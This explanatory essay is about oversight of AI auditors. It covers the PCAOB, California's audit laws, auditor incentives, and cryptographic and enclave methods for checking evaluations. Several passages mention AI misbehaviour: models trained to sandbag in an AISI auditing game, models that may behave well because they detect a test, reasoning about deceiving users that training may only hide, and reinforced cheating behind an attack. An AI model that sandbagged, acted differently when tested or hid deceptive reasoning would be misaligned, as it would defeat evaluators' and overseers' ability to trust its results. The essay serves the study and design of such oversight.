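The European audit rules will soon apply to a frontier developer. The Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 because it can search the web for its users, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. The stricter duties apply from January 2027, so the first audit should be due about a year later. It will cover ChatGPT's risks to users, elections and public security in Europe, but it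 probably won't reveal much about models that OpenAI hasn't released.

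## Who audits the auditors?

When X replaced a critical auditor with a more cautious one, people reading the new report couldn't tell how thorough the new auditor had been. Accounting faced the same problem earlier. In response to the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, which registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work and disciplines those that do it badly. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI.

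### How the accounting board works

A firm has to register with the board before it can audit companies listed in the United States. The board then inspects the firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 of these companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Inspectors read parts of the files from some of the firm's audits to check whether it had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. If it didn't, they record a "Part I.A" deficiency, named after the section of the inspection report where it appears.

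Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports that the board inspected 143 firms in 2025 and examined parts of 780 audits. The share with a Part I.A deficiency fell sharply for most kinds of firm:

| Type of firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The US "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| The six largest US firms (the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) | 26% | 13% |
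| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, published by the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own group, adds that inspectors focus on selected audits and risky areas, so deficiency rates may not represent a firm's work as a whole or allow fair comparisons between years. That warning is reasonable, but every deficient audit had ended in a signed opinion, and investors couldn't tell which opinions lacked enough evidence.

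Inspectors also criticise how a firm runs itself, such as how it supervises junior staff. The board keeps these quality-control criticisms private for 12 months, then publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems to the board's satisfaction. Under this policy of conditional disclosure, the PCAOB (2026) released withheld parts of an earlier report in March 2026 because the firm had missed the deadline, and did the same with two more reports in September.

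The threat of publication gives a firm a strong reason to cooperate, since it can keep a bad review private by improving. The board decides whether the improvements are good enough, which is better than taking the firm's word for it. But clients and investors may rely on a badly run firm for a year without knowing about its problems.

Suppose inspectors find that an evaluator's software counts crashed tests as safe refusals, making the models it tests look safer than they are. Under the accounting rule, the evaluator could keep the criticism private for 12 months, a long time in AI, while people went on trusting its old reports. An AI version of the rule should require the evaluator to correct published reports quickly, even if the details of its internal failings stay private for longer.

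### The leaked inspection plans

KPMG had a poor inspection record in the mid-2010s and hired people from the board. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market and supervises the board, a former inspector brought confidential information to KPMG, and people still working at the board passed on lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff reviewed those audits again and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived.

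KPMG learned of the scheme from an internal source in early 2017 and told the regulators. It dismissed several partners and in 2019 paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on training exams.

If a firm has done 100 audits and 25 are deficient, inspectors who examine 20 at random should find about five deficient ones. If the firm knows in advance which 20 they have chosen, it can fix those five. The inspectors will then find nothing wrong, even though about 20 deficient audits remain among the other 80.

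A body that oversaw AI auditors would have inspection plans, which can't help anyone build a weapon and do harm only if the inspected firm gets them before the inspection is over. It might also have much more dangerous material. If it collected the full file from every audit, it would hold details of the unfixed weaknesses of all the leading developers in one place.

It could avoid most of this by reading files at the auditor's office and taking away only its own conclusions. Choosing which audits to inspect at the last moment would also leave less time for a leak. Inspectors could still be tempted to please a future employer. To counter this kind of temptation, Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between the AI industry and auditing. The KPMG case suggests that inspectors who go to work for auditors need them too.

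### When a bad audit is worse than none

Clean audits can do a lot to protect a company from suspicion, as they did for Wirecard, a German payments company whose accounts EY approved for years. When journalists at the *Financial Times* reported signs of fraud in 2019, the German financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint that included the journalists. In June 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly in its bank accounts probably didn't exist. The audits had made the company's denials much easier to believe, though they weren't the only reason the regulator distrusted the critics.

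A weak audit can also lead other people to stop checking. Suppose a hospital tests AI models itself before using them and catches 60% of serious faults. It then starts buying models that come with an audit, and drops its own tests to save money. If the auditor catches only 20% of faults, the share that reaches patients doubles, from 40% to 80%. A good auditor might catch 90%, but the hospital can't tell from a public summary whether an auditor is good or weak. Unless someone else inspects the auditors, the hospital should keep running its own tests.

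### Proposals for AI

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho (2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI accountable and that the institutions around them need at least as much thought. They favour a body to oversee auditors, accreditation, and a national system for reporting harm caused by AI. They are especially interested in outsiders, such as researchers and journalists, who have no contract with the company they examine. Accreditation could matter a lot to them, since a company has good reason not to open its files to anyone who asks.

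Brundage and colleagues focus on auditors who do have contracts. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would develop the standards and the government would give final approval, which should let it move faster than a ministry without leaving the industry to write its own rules. Auditors could earn different tiers of certification and endorsements in particular specialities, so an organisation might be qualified to test biological safeguards but not to judge a company's computer security.

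Setting up such a body would require a law and probably take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of how good the existing audits are. The assessors would need to read the auditors' files, not just the public summaries.

### California's two laws

California acted first, though with much weaker institutions. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside AI audits, both dated 9 September 2026. One requires auditors to register, and the other creates a voluntary mark of expertise.

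Under the final text of the registration law, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). These are audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a frontier developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, because California requires the framework, but a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack might not.

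Registering is fairly easy. An auditor submits its contact details, its certifications, a short description of its services and the procedures it follows. It can redact trade secrets from these. It doesn't have to pass an exam, and the state has to announce that registration isn't an endorsement.

The duties after registration are more demanding. An auditor can't have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though it can charge a reasonable fee. It can't evaluate its own work, or assign anyone to the audit who was a company employee responsible for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. It must tell the company which matters it didn't assess and any important gaps in its access, and it must keep the evidence for at least ten years. Accounting firms can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's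 standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could join the company the day after finishing.

The agency can investigate complaints about an auditor, remove the auditor from the register, and refer the case to the Attorney General. The auditor first gets a chance to contest the removal or correct the problem. But the law doesn't provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. The auditor sends its report to the company, not to the state, and a company that got a lenient audit won't complain about it. So most useful complaints will have to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from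 retaliation.

The voluntary scheme, whose final text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), is more ambitious about expertise. By January 2028, the agency must develop criteria for designating some auditors as "independent verification organizations", based on their technical skill, methods and independence. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account poor standards, conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. It makes sense to include cybersecurity because an auditor that loses a developer's secrets can do more damage than one that writes a bad report.

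Developers don't have to hire any auditor, designated or not. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. An auditor that lost its designation could apparently stay on the register and keep working, so the sanction would mainly hurt the auditor's reputation.

SB 813 got weaker as it moved through the legislature, which was probably good in one respect. An early draft gave developers a legal defence against claims for injury or damage if an approved body had certified their model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had been careful, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under these drafts, an injured person could have lost their case because of a careless certificate. In the final law, a court can consider the audit but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive.

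The legislature also dropped a more useful proposal to have a new commission write standards for AI audits. The commission would have set minimum standards and more advanced ones for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law instead has the agency consider existing standards when it decides which auditors qualify, but few good standards exist for AI.

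California will register auditors from 2029 but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois will require audits from 2028 but has no system for overseeing the auditors. The simplest improvement would be for Illinois to accept only auditors that California, or another competent body, had checked properly.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

An overseer has less work to do if auditors have less reason to please their clients. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would raise its chance of losing the next contract by 30 percentage points. Reporting honestly would then cost it $300,000 on average. If an oversight body inspects one audit in ten and fines the auditor $500,000 for hiding a serious finding, hiding the finding would cost only $50,000 on average. An auditor that cared only about money would hide it. To change that, the overseer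 would have to inspect more than six audits in ten or raise the fine above $3 million.

Paying auditors from a common fund would remove some of the pressure on them to please developers. Each developer would contribute, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would pay a fixed fee for each audit. A company could no longer withhold the fee or offer a bigger one for a friendly report. But if it could choose its auditor, the auditor would still risk losing $300,000 by being honest.

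That cost mostly disappears if a regulator chooses the auditor and the fund pays. The auditor then has a reason to please the regulator, which is usually, but not always, better for the public. A regulator that wants to look tough might prefer auditors who exaggerate, while a government that wants its country's AI companies to win might prefer auditors who don't look very hard.

The best evidence for changing both payment and selection comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from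 a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one helped. Repeating the measurements may also be harder in AI audits. An overseer can rerun a test if the company has kept the same version of the model, but can't easily repeat an interview with an engineer who now knows what the auditor was looking for.

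Assigning auditors at random requires plenty of auditors, and frontier AI has very few. For some subjects, the regulator might find that the only two qualified organisations both work for the company's main rival. The regulator could let the company object to an auditor over a specific conflict of interest, as long as the company couldn't keep objecting until it got the one it wanted. Alternatively, the company could choose its own auditor but have to keep it for five years unless the overseer agreed to an early dismissal. The auditor would then have four or five years in which it couldn't lose the contract over a harsh report, though it might become more careful as the renewal approached.

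Developers sometimes give auditors free use of their models as well as money. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI for running OpenAI's models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire limited audit costs about the same. Nothing suggests that the credits softened METR's findings, but an investigator that depends on such credits could have to stop if the company cut them off.

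The investigators also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. A common fund could have paid for a different company's model to check the analysis. But the fund couldn't buy access to OpenAI's internal models or records unless OpenAI agreed or the law required it.

### Private or state auditors?

Governments could avoid some of these problems by doing the audits themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied when governments do this by comparing nine auditing systems, most of them American, in areas including aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The researchers scored each system on factors including how much harm outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risks were, how hard it was to check a company's claims and how sensitive the information was.

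Public bodies tended to be more involved where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence and check the auditors, though the companies' staff help collect it. Public bodies can't expand quickly when demand rises, so this is more practical in a concentrated market, where they may only have to deal with a few companies.

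Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those where testers can see some or all of the model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. Brundage and colleagues want a smaller role for the state, but both proposals rely on private auditors for much of the work.

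Sensitive information is one of the main reasons Stein and colleagues give for using state auditors. Public employees can get security clearances, and the law can give them access that a company can't refuse. But the study measured sensitivity by how governments classify the documents. Governments are more likely to classify information in fields they already control, so the link between sensitive information and state auditing may be somewhat circular. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the study compared who carries out audits, not how well they do it.

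A government may also want to exploit the weaknesses its auditors find. If a government tester discovers a previously unknown way to make a model write powerful cyberattacks, the country's intelligence agencies might prefer that nobody fix it. A private auditor has less reason to want the weakness left unfixed, but may be easier to hack.

A sensible compromise would be to split the evidence between government specialists and a private auditor. The specialists could test whether a model helps with biological weapons and give the auditor only their conclusion and how confident they are in it. The auditor would then assess whether the company had responded properly. Neither organisation would hold all the evidence, but each would rely on work it couldn't fully check, and the public report should say so.

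### Can the overseer be trusted?

The PCAOB is independent of the firms it inspects but not of politicians, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy it. It gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers, not from the firms it inspects, but the SEC approves the levy each year. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, though the Senate removed that part. The SEC replaced all but one of the board's members. In January 2026 it approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before (SEC, 2026), and Canadian Accountant puts the reduction in staff at about 5%.

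The SEC and the PCAOB also brought fewer actions against auditors in 2025, 39 compared with 58 in 2024, according to the Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026). Penalties fell by 66%, to $17.9 million. The PCAOB brought 84% of its actions before its chair resigned in July. According to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026), the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five units in November 2026, including a "Super Intelligence Unit".

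The Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the firms improved that much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he estimates that the rate would have fallen to between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the odds that chance explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. His calculation can't rule out the possibility that inspectors changed how they chose which audits to inspect.

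Kramer suspects that somebody removed findings before publication. An audit firm has 30 days to challenge a draft inspection report, and the board can change the draft. The firm can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. All four firms' reports had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July. The last report was for EY, whose deficiency rate had fallen from 28% to 5%. The board's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of the decision.

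He admits that this is speculation, and there are reasons to doubt it. Smaller American firms with much less political influence also improved a lot in 2025. Lobbying by the Big Four wouldn't explain that, though a general loosening of standards might. Jha quotes the board's chair as saying that the board was working to identify what had produced the results. Kramer's suspicion is hard to confirm or rule out because the law keeps the drafts, the firms' replies and any SEC review confidential, which may also prevent the board from giving an innocent explanation if there is one.

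An AI oversight body could reduce this problem by publishing a short account of what changed between draft and final reports. For example, it might disclose that inspectors proposed 14 findings about an auditor and the board removed six. It would add that four were removed because the auditor produced new evidence and two over the inspectors' objections. This would reveal nothing hazardous, and readers would know which decisions to ask about. Canada's accounting regulator became more open in March 2026, when it began publishing inspection reports on individual audit firms (CPAB, 2026).

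A shortage of expertise also weakens oversight. Stein and colleagues give a rough first estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. An overseer that only checks auditors needs fewer people, because it judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion and doesn't have to gather it all again. But its inspectors still have to notice, for example, that a model may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Few people can do that, and most of them already work for developers or auditors.

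Auditors could review one another instead. American accounting firms did this before 2002, but Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, passed a review by Deloitte around the time Enron collapsed. Specialists borrowed from other auditors could still help an oversight body if permanent staff make the decisions and the specialists can't benefit from a rival's punishment or expect a favour in return.

### Taking part without seeing the evidence

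People affected by AI can't read most of the evidence in an audit, but they can help decide what the auditor looks for. An auditor could publish its planned questions before starting and ask the public for more. Suppose a teachers' union asks whether a chatbot's safeguards against encouraging self-harm get weaker in long conversations with teenagers. The auditor can test this and publish the answer without revealing how to defeat the safeguards. If the auditor declines, it should have to explain why.

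The public also has evidence that auditors lack. The kind of national reporting system that Raji and colleagues favour could collect hundreds of complaints from parents about the same failure, including cases that the company never recorded. An auditor could then ask the company for its records of those conversations, and an oversight body could later check whether the auditor had followed up the complaints.

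California's laws give the public a fairly small role. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, but few people outside the audit will know enough to do so. The working groups under SB 813 must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency has to consult consumer groups, unions and other civil society organisations only "as appropriate", so these groups might have no say in which auditors qualify.

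An oversight body could also have a few members from outside the industry who can read everything. They would have to keep secrets from the people they represented, and the specialists could easily outnumber or outtalk them. They should therefore be able to publish a dissent that doesn't reveal the evidence or what the company did, such as "I voted against closing this complaint because the auditor accepted the company's explanation without checking it." A legislator who read that would know whom to summon and what to ask.

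## Can a finding be checked without releasing the evidence?

A member of an oversight body can warn the public by publishing a dissent, but people still have to take her word for it. Some methods let outsiders test part of an audit themselves, or have someone else test it, while the evidence stays secret. These range from simple methods that only require more people to difficult ones that use cryptography, which can give very strong guarantees about rather narrow claims.

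### Repeating the work and planting flaws

A second auditor can redo the most important steps. In the earlier example, 46 of 200 dangerous requests got past a safeguard. The second auditor could resend all 200, grade the answers without seeing the first auditor's grades, and recalculate the failure rate. Models don't give the same answer every time, so the second auditor might count 40 or 52 failures even if neither auditor made a mistake, but somebody would have to explain a count of 90.

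The public summary could then name the second auditor, list the steps it repeated and say whether the results agreed. Agreement is good evidence that the first auditor didn't invent or miscalculate its results. But if the company gave both auditors the same incomplete logs, they could agree and both be wrong. The second auditor should therefore choose some of the samples itself.

An overseer can also plant flaws to estimate how many an auditor misses. Suppose the overseer hides 20 flaws in a copy of a company's monitoring system, and the auditor finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. That 75% detection rate suggests there were about 40 real flaws and the auditor missed ten. But with only 20 planted flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%, so the auditor may have missed between three and 30 real flaws. The estimate also assumes that real flaws are as easy to find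 as planted ones, and they may well be harder.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran a similar exercise on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. One team trained five models, some to underperform and others to serve as decoys, and gave them distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. Another team tried to identify the sandbaggers. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, changing the prompts didn't reliably expose them. Training a model on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out its hidden ability, but sometimes improved the decoys too. An overseer who plants flaws should also include clean examples, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

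### Sealing a report with hashes

An auditor can commit to a secret report by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the text. Anyone who sees the report later can then check that it is the same one. Cryptographers call this a commitment. SHA-256, a common method, turns any text into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but a tiny change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to a text that is too long and unpredictable to guess.

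Hashing each paragraph of the report separately is more useful than hashing the whole report, because with a single hash the auditor would have to release the full text to prove anything. Suppose the report has eight paragraphs, and the third gives a filter's failure rate as 12%. Before hashing each paragraph, the auditor adds a salt, a long random string that it keeps secret. Without the salt, someone who guessed the third paragraph's wording could hash it with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which version matched.

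The auditor then joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes. It repeats this to get two hashes, then one, called the root. This structure is a Merkle tree. When the auditor finishes the report, it publishes the eight paragraph hashes and the root, which is short enough to print in a newspaper.

A year later, after the company has repaired the filter, the auditor releases the third paragraph and its salt. A reader hashes them together and compares the result with the third hash on the list. If she kept only the root, she needs three more hashes:

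- the hash of paragraph four;
- the joint hash of paragraphs one and two;
- the joint hash of paragraphs five to eight.

She combines these with her own hash in the right order and should get the root. If the auditor had changed 12% to 2%, the result wouldn't match the root. For a report of 1,000 paragraphs, she would need only ten extra hashes. She can also see from the list that seven of the eight paragraphs are still hidden.

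A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the paragraph, but the paragraph could still be false. If the real failure rate was 40% and the auditor wrote 12%, the hash would still match. The number of hidden paragraphs can mislead too, because an auditor could put a scandal in one paragraph and trivial details in the other six.

The company might also persuade the auditor to drop a finding before anything is hashed. The auditor should therefore publish one root before the company sees the draft and another for the final report. If the company and the auditor later disagree about what the draft contained, a reviewer can check a copy against the first root. In Illinois, an Attorney General who obtained the full report in court could confirm that it was the version the auditor had hashed.

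A company can commit to its model in the same way. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe committing to a model's weights with a short fingerprint and later revealing only chosen parts. Hashes might also protect an answer key. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a way to test models on sensitive subjects without exposing unnecessary details of the correct answers. If an evaluator published only hashes of the answers, a developer could check whether its model had got one right, but would learn very little from a wrong answer. This works best when a question has one exact answer that is too long to guess.

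### Why evaluators need secrets from developers

Most of the secrets in an audit belong to the developer, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need protection too, and that current methods rarely provide it. They define the problem with sets. P<sub>M</sub> is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P<sub>E</sub> is the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and R<sub>M</sub> is what the owner requires from the evaluator. They have a mutual privacy problem when neither overlap is empty:

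P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

A model's developer and its evaluator each need something that the other wants to hide. The developer may want to hide the model's weights, its training data and the details of its safeguards. The evaluator may want to hide its questions and scoring method, so that nobody builds a model just to score well. But when the evaluator tests a model through the developer's interface, the developer's computers receive every question. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but the evaluator has to trust it to comply.

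Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information too. For example, an evaluator may need to know that the version of a model a company sells is the one it tested. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. A hash of the weights could probably serve as the identifier.

Secrecy can also protect a bad evaluator. If developers and the public can't see the test questions, they can't point out ambiguous ones. An evaluator that hides its tests from developers should therefore have to show them to someone else who can criticise them, such as an auditor oversight body.

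### The Google DeepMind pilot

In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, without either side handing over its secrets. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how they ran the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory. The chip's maker builds secret numbers into it, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of the software that the enclave is running. Before sending anything, each side can check that hash against the software it agreed to, a process called attestation. In theory, the computer's owner can't read the data or secretly change the software unless the chip's maker helps.

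That protects one user from the computer's owner, but AVERI and Google also needed protection from each other, and either might want to hide some of its code. Under the design, each side can hide parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved operations, such as addition, that can't send data out of the enclave. No code runs until both sides approve it, and they decide in advance who gets the results.

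The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons keeps for its AILuminate safety test, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

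Both evaluations worked, and Trask and colleagues believe they were the first to combine one organisation's secret model with another's secret test. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British institute used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that made the pilot's software. But the public didn't learn from the 2026 pilot how safe Gemini is. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

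Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, the maker of the graphics processor, and was not measured in the pilot. They say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report is more cautious. Replacing all of Google's private code with open-source parts would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor restrict to approved operations. Outsiders couldn't confirm which source code the enclave's operating system came from, because they couldn't rebuild it exactly. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

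Google therefore owned the model, the computer and the service that verified the computer. Nothing suggests that Google read the prompts, but AVERI had to trust it more than the announcement implies. Later tests may be able to reduce this reliance. NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment*, a 2025 review that Google commissioned, notes that the platform now works with an independent verification service from Intel.

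Experts also differ on how well enclaves resist someone with physical access to the machine. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that enclaves aren't designed to be secure against physical attackers, so users have to judge separately where the machine is and who runs it. Google ran the machine in the pilot. An evaluator with especially dangerous questions might reasonably insist on a data centre not owned by the company it is testing.

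Attestation also covers only what the enclave's designers include in the hash. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the enclaves that WhatsApp uses to run AI on private messages. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), it advised developers never to trust data that the hash doesn't cover. An evaluator should ask for a list of what the hash leaves out.

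### Linking a published result to a model

An enclave is more useful to the public if it also publishes the result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed one that does this in *Attestable Audits* (2025). It runs a test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to a single overall result. The statement goes into a public log. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave gets a signed statement that her answer came from the model with that result. This would make it very hard for the company to pass an audit with one model and secretly sell her another.

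Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. It handled fewer than two tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The Google pilot used a protected graphics processor, so much of this slowdown is probably avoidable now.

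The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. An audit of a compressed model may therefore not accurately describe the product customers use, even if every signature is valid.

Users of this system have to trust whoever makes the secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which result to believe. This makes the audit easier to believe but increases the risk of a leak, because each extra system needs a copy of the model and the questions, and a breach of any one of them could expose both.

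### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a hardware maker. They convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend Ben thinks they are identical. Ben puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls are different, but he still doesn't know which is red.

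To prove something about an AI model, a company first commits to the model's weights. Software turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations, and the company proves that it knows hidden numbers that satisfy them all. As with Ben's swaps, random challenges make it almost impossible to cheat. Much of the work is checking enormous sums. Xia and colleagues explain that one common method halves the problem each round, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. The proof shows that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular question.

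Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow because the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips weren't built for. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

In 2024, South, Camuto and colleagues showed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* how a company could prove that a secret model had achieved a stated score on a public test. The largest language model in the paper was tiny. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles much larger models, and proves how well a model does at its training objective on text that an auditor chooses.

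| Source | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | One token of output | 2,781 seconds |
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion | One pass over a 1,024-token prompt | 33.6 seconds |
| Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | One step of fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens | 327 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | Some of the operations in one pass over 512 tokens | 130.6 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights |

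These times come from different machines and methods, so they show only roughly how fast the field has progressed. Even the same software can give very different times. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388.3 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, using the same prover as Xia and colleagues.

Xia and colleagues cite one system that proves up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At that rate, proving a million tokens would take four days. Frontier models are much larger, and an AI agent can produce a huge amount of text. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still rated proofs of this kind "Requires R&D" because the overhead blocked their use on frontier models.

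That judgement may already be too pessimistic for medium-sized models. Xia and colleagues also list a system called Attestable, whose maker claims it can prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. If that is right, the computation needed for proofs would no longer be the main obstacle for many models. But the claim comes from the maker's blog and has not been peer reviewed.

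Auditors could also save money by checking only some answers. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge a company to prove that a past answer came from the model it had committed to. If the company secretly used a different model for 5% of its answers, 100 random challenges would have a 99.4% chance of catching it at least once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a spot check that needs less computation. The company commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation and reveals those along one path through the model. The check takes milliseconds, but it gives weaker assurance than a full proof and reveals some of the weights.

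Even if full proofs were easy to produce, they wouldn't make a bad test good. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A company might prove beyond reasonable doubt that its model refused 95% of the dangerous requests on a list, but the requests might have been too easy to refuse, or the model might have refused them because it detected the test.

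### Interviews, culture and the choice of question

Much of the most important evidence in an audit can't be checked like a calculation. If an auditor hashes her notes from an interview with an engineer, she can later prove that she didn't change them, but not that the engineer told the truth or felt safe enough to mention what worried him. A good safety culture is just as hard to prove mathematically, because it depends on things like whether managers would delay a launch after a bad test result.

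MINT Research reports that Apollo Research wants outsiders to review how developers respond to warning signs during training. Suppose a company sees a model reasoning about how to deceive its users and trains it on nicer-looking reasoning. One such correction may be sensible, but Apollo worries that many together could have much the same effect as training the model directly to make its reasoning look good. This problem would remain even if the company proved that it carried out each training step as it said, so somebody has to read the whole series of decisions and ask the staff why they made them.

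An auditor can also do everything correctly without examining the most important question. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI that their Hugging Face investigation would not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training or how to address it. On the day they published their report, OpenAI disclosed that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that the behaviour had then been reinforced. Another auditor could have repeated every step of the investigation and confirmed every hash without learning why the agents behaved as they did.

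## What does an auditor owe the public when it causes harm or discovers danger?

To measure how well an AI model can break into computers, an evaluator has to let it try. In 2026, several of these tests reached real organisations that had never agreed to take part. An evaluator might also do no damage but find a danger too urgent to wait for the report, while its contract forbids it from telling anyone outside the company that hired it. In both situations, the evaluator knows something that people outside the company need to know, and the company may not want it disclosed.

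### The tests that reached real companies

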